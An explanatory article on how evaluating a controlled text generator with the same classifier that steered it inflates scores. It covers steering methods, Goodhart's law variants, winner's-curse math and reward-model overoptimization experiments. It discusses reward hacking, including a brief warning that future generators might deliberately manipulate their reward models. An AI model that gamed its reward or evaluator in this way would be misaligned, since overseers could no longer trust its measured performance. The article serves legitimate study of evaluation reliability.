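# Circularity when the same classifier both trains and evaluates a controlled generator

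## How one classifier comes to both steer and grade a generator

Controlled generation is the task of getting a generative model to produce outputs with a chosen property, called the *attribute*, such as a positive tone, a given topic, or an absence of insults. A model trained or steered to do this is a *controlled generator*. Suppose a developer wants a language model to write positive film reviews. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing from those probabilities. The developer pushes the model towards text that scores highly on a sentiment classifier, a second program that estimates the probability that a review is positive. The developer then generates a thousand reviews, runs the same classifier on them, and reports that 95% are positive.

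The 95% figure is accurate as a measure of the classifier's output, but the share of reviews that are actually positive may differ. The steering favoured whatever raises the classifier's score, whether or not it makes a review more positive.

In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) gave a version of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) the opening words of 600 film reviews from the site IMDB. They steered the continuations with a sentiment classifier and measured success by the same classifier's average score. They reasoned that a classifier used for steering can count as the "ground truth" for the attribute.

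An attribute classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a function f that maps any text y to a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold (often 0.5) turns that number into a yes or a no. This procedure does not guarantee that f detects the attribute itself. If positive reviews in the training set contain more exclamation marks, exclamation marks will raise the score.

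### Where a classifier can enter

A classifier can steer a generator before the generator exists, by determining what goes into its training data. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open multilingual language model, describes training language-specific toxicity classifiers and dropping the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. Filtering alone is enough to make an evaluation circular if the same classifier later scores the generator's outputs. This happens in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making language models less toxic. It includes a comparison method that replaces every training example scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, and then also uses Detoxify to score the finished model's outputs. The paper acknowledges the overlap and presents it as the best case for a defender who relies on filtering.

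Alternatively, the classifier's score can serve as the training signal. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log odds that a text is positive as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-reward outputs more likely. The quantity they maximised was

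R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where x is the opening text, y the continuation, r the classifier's log odds, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term is a penalty. Averaged over outputs, it equals β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's output distribution has moved from the original one. Without it, Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text.

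In their main experiments, r was a *reward model*, which is trained to predict human preference. This one was trained on people's choices of the best of four texts. A reward model plays the same role here as a sentiment classifier. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a similar film-review task, in which GPT-2 completes a partial review and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward.

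In the film-review experiment of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 review openings. A sentiment classifier scored the completions, and each set of four was paired in all six possible ways to give training examples of a better and a worse completion. *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020) surveys older methods in which a classifier trains alongside the generator and supplies part of the generator's loss, the quantity that training minimises.

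It is also possible to leave the generator's parameters alone and intervene during *decoding*, while the model is choosing tokens. The best-known method of this kind is PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built on GPT-2. As it writes, GPT-2 stores numerical summaries of the text so far, its hidden states H, and computes the next token's probabilities from them. PPLM nudges these stored states before each token:

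ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here p(a | H + ΔH) is the classifier's probability for the attribute a. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden states raises the log of this probability fastest. α sets the step size, and γ sets how strongly the gradient is normalised. The shift ΔH starts at zero, and PPLM repeats the update three to ten times. GPT-2 then recomputes its next-token probabilities from the shifted states and draws a token, and the cycle repeats for the next one. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used a single-layer classifier on top of GPT-2's own representations, with about a thousand parameters per attribute compared with GPT-2's 345 million.

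According to the PPLM paper, unchecked updates quickly lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", so PPLM uses two safeguards. It adds a KL term to the gradient step, and it samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of the steered and unsteered probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the steered side. These safeguards keep the text fluent but don't check whether the classifier is right.

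FUDGE, from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, needs no gradients at all. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(a | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far)

The last factor is the language model's ordinary output, and the one before it comes from a classifier. Suppose the text so far is "The plot was", and the model gives "thin" a probability of 0.6, "clear" 0.3 and "superb" 0.1. With each of these words added, the classifier puts the chance of a positive review at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, so "thin" goes from the most likely word to the least likely.

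The classifier has to score an unfinished sentence for what the finished text will be like, so Yang and Klein trained it on every prefix of each labelled example, paired with the complete text's label. To save computation, FUDGE considers only the 200 tokens the language model ranks highest.

Other decoding methods combine these components differently. Ahmed and colleagues simulate a continuation for each candidate token and use the classifier's gradient to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) defines the "energy" of a whole sentence as the sum of a fluency term and a weighted classifier term, −log p(positive | sentence). A sampler proposes changing one word at a time and tends to accept changes that lower the energy.

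Finally, a classifier can pick among finished outputs. In *best-of-n* sampling, the generator draws n responses to the same prompt, the classifier or reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a larger n raises the expected score but requires more generation. Because the scorer works "as a reranker rather than as a training objective" (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

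A developer can combine these routes. The full version of PPLM uses the attribute classifier twice before any evaluation. It shifts the hidden states with the classifier's guidance, draws several samples, discards the repetitive ones, and keeps the sample that the classifier scores highest.

### The control score

Researchers usually report how well the steering worked with a *control score*, which is either the share of outputs that an evaluator labels as having the intended attribute or the evaluator's average score for the outputs. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, call the share "control effectiveness". The evaluator can be a person, but it is usually a classifier.

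One reason to grade with a classifier is volume. For each sentiment system, Lorandi and Belz generated a positive and a negative text from each of 7,231 prompts under each of three random seeds, or more than 43,000 texts in total. A classifier can grade that many with little effort. Dathathri and colleagues, by contrast, used nine human annotators and collected 1,620 annotations for their main sentiment comparison. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about search engines, where human assessors need coordination, training and a lot of time, while a language model can label documents almost instantly.

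People also disagree about which text is best. When Ziegler and his co-authors chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed only about 60% of the time (random guessing would give 25%). A fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score, so in principle two research groups can compare their systems, but in practice they often can't. Lorandi and Belz point to three papers on sentiment control that used three different classifiers on three different sets of prompts.

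Convenience probably also matters more than people admit, since a developer who has just steered a model with a classifier already has that classifier running and can use it to grade the output.

### A score that depends on itself

The control score of a generator g is the average of e(y) over outputs y drawn from g, where e is the evaluator. If e had no influence on g, this is an ordinary measurement. The evaluator makes mistakes, but the outputs do not result from a search for those mistakes.

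Suppose a steering classifier f acts on the generator by any of the routes above, and call the resulting generator g_f. The score is then the average of e(y) over outputs y drawn from g_f. If e and f are the same classifier, the score is the average of f(y) over those outputs, and the evaluation is circular because f scores outputs that it helped shape.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give the same definition for machine translation, under the name "metric interference". An ordinary quality metric M computes a score M(x, h(x), r) from a source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r. Under interference, the translation also depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a metric whose errors correlate with M's, and the score becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r). They call the interference direct when the metric is used to choose among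 outputs at test time, as in best-of-n, and indirect when it influences the model's parameters, as in data filtering and reward training.

Dietz and colleagues illustrate the problem with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by how well their words match a search query. If someone declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones and then evaluated BM25 on finding relevant documents, it would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the test. A sentiment classifier that grades its own steering is a less extreme case of the same problem, because the generator seldom reaches the maximum score and the classifier does carry real information about sentiment. The control score's *inflation* is the amount by which it overstates how far the outputs really have the attribute.

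A circular score is not always a mistake, though. Ziegler and colleagues used their review classifier to test whether their training procedure could optimise a *known* target. The classifier's score is the right measure for that question, because the classifier is the target. *Direct Preference Optimization* likewise calls its sentiment classifier the "ground-truth reward model". The score becomes a problem when someone uses it to support a different claim, that the reviews are positive.

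This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 while discussing monetary policy, arguing that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar short wording in 1997.

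### How much the two classifiers share

The obvious remedy is an *outside evaluator*, which scores the outputs but had no part in the steering. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore report accuracy on both an "internal" and an "external" classifier, remarking that high internal accuracy is "natural" when the method samples from the internal classifier. But outside evaluators vary widely, as the set-ups of four of the works above show.

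| Work and attribute | Steering classifier | Evaluator | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues, sentiment | BERT-based, trained on IMDB film reviews | The same classifier | Everything |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, sentiment | BERT-based, trained on Yelp reviews | Another BERT classifier, trained on Yelp reviews | Pretrained base, source of labelled text |
| Yang and Klein, formality | Small recurrent network, trained on sentences about entertainment and music | Small recurrent network, trained on sentences about family and relationships | Architecture, parent dataset |
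| Dathathri and colleagues, sentiment | One layer on GPT-2's representations, trained on film reviews | Separate classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews | Genre, roughly the same idea of sentiment |

(BERT is a language model that researchers often take as a starting point and adapt into a classifier.)

The important feature of each row is its scope for *shared errors*, which are mistakes that the steering classifier and the evaluator both make on the same outputs. Two classifiers trained on the same labels learn from the same mislabelled examples and have the same gaps in their training data. If the training set contains no sarcasm, for example, neither has had a chance to learn it. A *held-out evaluator*, trained on labelled data that the steering classifier never saw, removes this source of shared errors.

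Some circularity can remain even when a second classifier does the grading. Two classifiers built on the same pretrained base start with the same internal representation of language, so a distinction that one represents weakly is likely to be weak in the other. Pombal and colleagues make this argument about translation metrics, most of which have similar training data and architectures. They point out that switching to a second metric helps only if the two have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgement.

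A shared definition of the attribute is harder to remove, because it can remain even when the data, architecture and base model all change. For one of their tasks, completing a rhyming couplet, Yang and Klein defined success with a rule-based checker for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. They note that the rules count some of Shakespeare's lines as failures, for instance where he used archaic pronunciations or loose rhymes. Any evaluator built to those rules would fail the same lines, even if its code were written independently.

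Circularity can also arise with human judges. Ziegler and colleagues trained their models on human labels bought from the company Scale AI, then had the same pool of labellers judge the results. They call this "perilous" because their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

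## Theory: why optimising a classifier's score inflates it

A classifier does not need a systematic bias for its score to rise faster than the attribute. Random mistakes are enough, as long as someone selects outputs by the score. Let the steering score of an output be

S = A + Z

where A is the true attribute (how positive a review actually is) and Z is the classifier's error on that review. Suppose that A and Z both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and that they are independent, so the classifier is no more likely to overrate a warm review than a cold one.

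Over all outputs the errors average out to zero. Among high-scoring outputs they don't, because a review can reach a high score by being very positive or by attracting a large positive error, and most high scorers have some of both. The expected true attribute at a given score is

E[A | S] = S × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from the attribute. If a third of the variance is error, then on average a third of any high score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply this formula to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They prove that it stays approximately right for non-normal errors, provided the errors are small and bounded and the true attribute is normally distributed.

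Now let Var(A) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.5, so the score has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. A generator writes 16 reviews for one opening, and the classifier keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages about 1.77 × 1.22 = 2.16. Two thirds of that, 1.44, is true attribute, and the remaining 0.72 is inflation. The chosen review is still much more positive than a random one, but the score overstates the gain by half.

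Economists know this effect from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) makes the same comparison for best-of-n. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

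The variances in the formula are variances among the candidates for one prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the error into a part that all candidates share and a part that differs between them, and only the second part can affect which candidate wins. If a classifier overrates every review of a horror film by the same amount, choosing among 16 reviews of one horror film doesn't increase that error. But if the 16 reviews are almost equally positive, the winner's lead comes mostly from error. With Var(A) = 0.1 and Var(Z) still 0.5, the winner scores about 1.37 and its true value is 0.23.

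Hu and Tang checked their version of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the researchers compared each rewrite's score on a small set of test questions with its accuracy on held-out questions. The formula predicted the fraction of the winning rewrite's measured advantage that was real, with an average error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real. Their noise came from the small number of questions, so more questions reduced it. A classifier's error on a particular text is harder to remove, because running the classifier again gives the same error.

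### What an outside evaluator detects

Suppose an outside evaluator scores the same winning reviews, with E = A + W, where its error W also has a variance of 0.5. If W is independent of Z, selecting on S does not favour outputs with a high W. The evaluator's errors therefore average zero among the winners, and its average score is the correct 1.44.

If the two classifiers share some of their errors, selecting for a high Z also selects for a high W. The expected error of the evaluator is then

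E[W | S] = S × Cov(Z, W) / (Var(A) + Var(Z))

If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, their covariance is 0.25. This adds 2.16 × 0.25 / 1.5 = 0.36 to the evaluator's score, which is then 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.80.

| Who scores the best of 16 | Average score | Share of the inflation missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering classifier | 2.16 | All |
| Outside evaluator, error correlation 0.9 | 2.09 | 90% |
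| Outside evaluator, error correlation 0.5 | 1.80 | 50% |
| Outside evaluator, independent errors | 1.44 | None |

In general, the evaluator misses a fraction Cov(Z, W) / Var(Z) of the inflation. This fraction equals the correlation between the two errors when they have the same variance, but it can be larger when the evaluator is noisier. If Var(W) were 1 and the correlation still 0.5, the evaluator would miss 71% of the inflation.

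The drop from the steering score to the outside score is therefore usually a minimum estimate of the inflation. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the drop is 0.36 and the true inflation is twice that. The drop would exaggerate the inflation only if the two classifiers tended to err in opposite directions, which seems unlikely for classifiers trained for the same task.

A developer can't work out the error correlation from how well the two classifiers agree. In the example, their scores have a correlation of 0.83 over ordinary outputs, but two classifiers with fully independent errors, each with a variance of 0.2, would show the same correlation. With independent errors, the outside evaluator would detect all of the inflation, whereas in the example it detects half. Telling these cases apart takes some independent knowledge of A, which in practice means human labels.

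### When selecting by score does no harm

The inflation in the worked example comes from treating S as an estimate of A. If the developer multiplied every score by two thirds, the ranking would stay the same, so best-of-16 would pick the same review, but the reported value would be 1.44. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes!"

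The same correction exists for classifiers that give probabilities. A classifier is *calibrated* on a set of texts if, for every score, the share of texts with that score that have the attribute equals the score. For example, 80% of the texts scored 0.8 have it. Best-of-n selects outputs only by their scores. If the winner scores 0.8, any other review with that score would have won in its place, so the winner is a random draw from the reviews scoring 0.8 that this generator writes for this opening. If 80% of those are positive, the winner has an 80% chance of being positive, regardless of the number of candidates. Averaged over many winners, the score equals the share that are positive. A classifier calibrated on these reviews can therefore both select and grade outputs without inflation, even though the evaluation is circular in form.

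The conditions are demanding, though. The classifier must be calibrated on this generator's outputs, and most sentiment classifiers learn from reviews that people wrote.

The classifier must also be calibrated for each prompt. Suppose that reviews scoring 0.8 are positive 90% of the time after one opening and 70% of the time after another, and that the two openings produce such reviews equally often. The classifier is then calibrated at 0.8 overall. But if the first opening often produces reviews that score above 0.8, best-of-n will pick those instead, and most of the selected reviews that score 0.8 will come from the second opening, where the score is too high.

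Calibration also has to hold at the top of the range. Best-of-1,000 typically picks from the top 0.1% of outputs, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs contains about one of those, which is too few to check calibration there. The argument also covers only the average probability. If the developer instead counts every output above 0.5 as a success, ten selected outputs scored 0.8 each give a control score of 100% when about eight are positive.

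Without calibration, the result depends on how the true attribute changes as the score rises. In the ordinary case, outputs get better as the score rises up to some point and worse beyond it. A larger n then helps at first, and may start to hurt once most winners come from beyond that point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true value of the winners changes direction at most once as n grows. It holds in the ordinary case, but their claim that it holds for any bounded true value is too broad, because a true value that rises and falls repeatedly along the score can make the average change direction several times.

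### Outputs that the original generator almost never writes

Best-of-n selection can make a given text at most n times as likely, because each of the n draws has the original chance of producing it. If the generator writes a text once in a billion attempts, best-of-16 outputs it at most 16 times in a billion. Calibration on the generator's ordinary outputs therefore offers some protection against inflated scores.

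Steering by gradients, as in PPLM, has no such limit. Suppose the score is S = A + F, where F is a feature unrelated to sentiment, such as how often a review names the director. Let A have a variance of 1 among ordinary outputs and F a variance of 0.01. Because F hardly varies in the training data, giving it the wrong weight barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, and training does little to correct it. Under best-of-n, only about 1% of the gain in score comes from F. But a gradient step follows the direction that raises S fastest, no matter how little ordinary text varies in that direction. A and F raise S equally per unit, so half of the gain is now error, even though the classifier is the same.

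In reinforcement learning, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective that Ziegler and colleagues used multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. Outputs with equal scores are still treated alike, so the calibration argument holds in principle. But the multiplier has no upper limit. With β = 0.1, if one output's reward is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The trained generator can then produce mostly texts that nobody would have seen in any sample from the original one, so nobody can have checked the classifier's calibration on them. Real training also doesn't reach the exact solution. It adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, and may settle on one high-scoring style and neglect other outputs with the same score.

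Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example in which optimising a model's prediction leads to the worst outcome even though the model is accurate on its training data. An analyst chooses one setting, t, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line until t reaches a point t₀, then falls back to zero at t = 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data spread evenly over the range. With t₀ = 0.99, the line fits almost perfectly, because it is badly wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. But the line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the best possible outcome and the true outcome is zero.

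The example is about choosing a treatment, but t could also stand for how much praise a review contains, with the last hundredth of the range being text so effusive that readers take it for sarcasm. Best-of-16 sampling from evenly spread values would pick a value in that last hundredth about 15% of the time. An optimiser that maximises the prediction would pick the worst value there every time.

This also affects held-out evaluators. Bastani and colleagues assume unlimited data, so a second line fitted to a separate sample is identical to the first and repeats its error. They prove a similar result for a model of the right form whose training penalises large weights to limit overfitting. When two features almost always occur together in the data and only one of them matters, the penalty divides the weight between them. Every model trained this way divides it in nearly the same way, so separate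 training data doesn't make the errors independent.

They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with employment outcomes that no assignment policy could improve on average. Evaluating policies with predictive models still showed apparent gains of around 60%. Their survey of the journal *Management Science* suggests that this mistake is also common outside language modelling. Of 55 papers that used estimates to optimise a decision, 35 evaluated the decision with the same model that had produced it.

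### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These mechanisms fit into the classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its link to the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the two-variable model above, where selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. For example, best-of-16 may keep a lukewarm review because the classifier happened to overrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. Rescaling the score corrects the reported value but doesn't improve the selected review. Selecting with the noisy classifier gave a review with a true value of 1.44, whereas a perfect classifier would have given 1.77.

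*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A sentiment classifier may have learned from reviews in which more praise meant a warmer opinion. A steered generator that puts "wonderful" into every sentence has left that range, because no reviewer writes like that. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The classifier may have learned an approximation, like the straight line above, that works only for ordinary texts, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the same account of reward models, in which strong optimisation moves the generator towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

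In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that no longer holds once an optimiser changes the measure directly. Exclamation marks in positive reviews are evidence of enthusiasm when people write the text, but a generator can add them to a dull review and raise the score without changing the opinion. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

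*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Suppose a developer filters training data with a well-known toxicity classifier, and people who post abuse have learned which spellings get past it. The filtered data will still contain insults with those spellings. A generator trained on the data may reproduce them, and if the same classifier then grades the generator, it will miss them again. The generator itself could also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but warned that later systems might be.

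If only regressional Goodhart were at work, the true attribute would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

### Rare but very large errors

The two-variable model also depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Incomes and financial returns are examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the error distribution.

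Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on KL divergence doesn't protect against such errors when they are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above T is 1/T³, and a generator shifts just enough probability, 10/T, onto outputs with errors that large. The average score goes up by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 when T is 10,000 and about 0.0003 when T is a million. The generator very rarely produces an output with an extremely high score and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before, so the average true attribute hardly changes. With a normal error of variance 1, the same shift would require a KL divergence of about 5T, which a KL penalty would prevent.

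The same question arises for a simpler optimisation method, in which the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold step by step. Kwa and colleagues cover both methods, but several of their results require the error to be independent of the true attribute. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that requirement for the threshold method and analyses two cases. The table summarises the results.

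| Error | Relation to the true attribute | Method | What happens to the true attribute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | Any | KL divergence held near zero | Can stay at its original level while the score grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Light tail | Independent | KL penalty made weaker and weaker | Grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Heavy tail | Independent | Rising threshold | Returns to its original average | Kwa and colleagues |
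| Light tail | Independent | Rising threshold | Grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Normal | Correlated | Rising threshold | Grows without limit, if it varies more than the error does | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Heavy tail | Largest errors on the worst outputs | Rising threshold | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

The heavy-tailed results of Kwa and colleagues hold only if the true attribute has a lighter tail than the error. Where the table shows the attribute growing without limit, the attribute must also have no upper bound.

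The result in the first row proves only that such generators exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow in practice. The result matters mainly for unbounded rewards such as log odds, because a probability between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it could have missed a few extreme errors.

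According to the table, optimisation should keep helping when errors have light tails, but Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect the reason is that the independence assumption fails. In their example, the classifier errs only on mediocre outputs. The true attribute is normal with a variance of 1. Outputs between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The classifier is unbiased at every level of the attribute, and none of its errors has a heavy tail. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent output. As the threshold rises, the average true value therefore levels off instead of growing.

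That worry seems realistic for text classifiers. A clear, well-written positive review is easy to classify, but a classifier's score can be wildly wrong on odd or broken text.

### How far the labels can carry the steering

Some recent theory bears on how far a developer can optimise against the steering classifier before it stops helping. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study highly capable agents in complex environments and measure how many bits of information a proxy reward contains about the true one. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximises the proxy does worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large number of bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good results.

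Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a bound that is easier to apply to a language model. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that people have compared M pairs of responses. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

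where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt.

Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. With plenty of labels, the bound on the true gain is then 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ that a perfect classifier would achieve. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term in the minimum is about 8.7. Once the KL divergence passes 8.7, the bound stays at about 4.2σ, although the score may well keep rising with further steering. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise that limit by only 4%.

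## Experiments with a simulated ground truth

Nobody can directly observe the true attribute A in the formulas above. Human ratings approximate it, but tracking the gap between score and truth at every stage of steering would take more ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, to define the truth. They could query it as often as they liked.

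### The gold model and its proxies

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. A language model wrote pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores decided which response in each pair counted as better. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 such comparisons and set aside a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to steer a generator, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score of the outputs.

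Here the proxy is the steering classifier, and inflation is the amount by which its score exceeds the gold score. To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the unsteered generator's average score was zero, and rescaled the proxies' scores using a validation set.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on single prompts vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

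### Two curves and a stopping point

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the steered generator and the original one. The average gold score R followed one formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

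The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The gold score therefore rises until d = α/(2β), where it peaks at α²/(4β), and then falls. At twice that distance, the selected outputs are no better than unselected ones.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 candidates. Going half that distance takes only 12 candidates and gives a gain of 0.94, three quarters of the maximum. Going past the peak also reduces the gain little at first. With 60,000 candidates the gain is still 1.16, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

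Reinforcement learning does not slow the growth of d in this way. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero.

A developer can't find either peak by watching the proxy's score, because it keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the "hacking threshold" and give an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding it. The algorithm needs examples with known true scores, so the developer still needs a measurement independent of the proxy.

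Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is unusually good evidence for a fitted curve, since they could not have adjusted it to the new data. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. They also tested it only by fitting the early part of existing runs and extrapolating to the rest.

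They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, so the laws predict how good the outputs really are but not the inflation, which also depends on the proxy score.

### What moved the peak

With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined later and more gradually. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β shrank as proxy size increased.

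More labels also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't need fewer labels to pass the threshold, and warned that this contradicted other internal findings.

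A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from steering. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At any given KL divergence, runs with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score, even though developers add the penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

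KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning required far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. When the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### How well a model can stand in for people

The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so the gold score can't be used to detect any weakness they might share. Unlike human labels, the labels were also free of noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as the preferred one.

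In the riddle example, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the pothole counts as the better answer in this experiment. But the gold model is also a classifier applied to unusual text, and its errors are treated as truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

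Shared weaknesses and clean labels probably make the measured inflation too small, while the gold model's own errors on strange outputs could make it too large or too small. The shape of the curves is therefore better evidence than their exact numbers.

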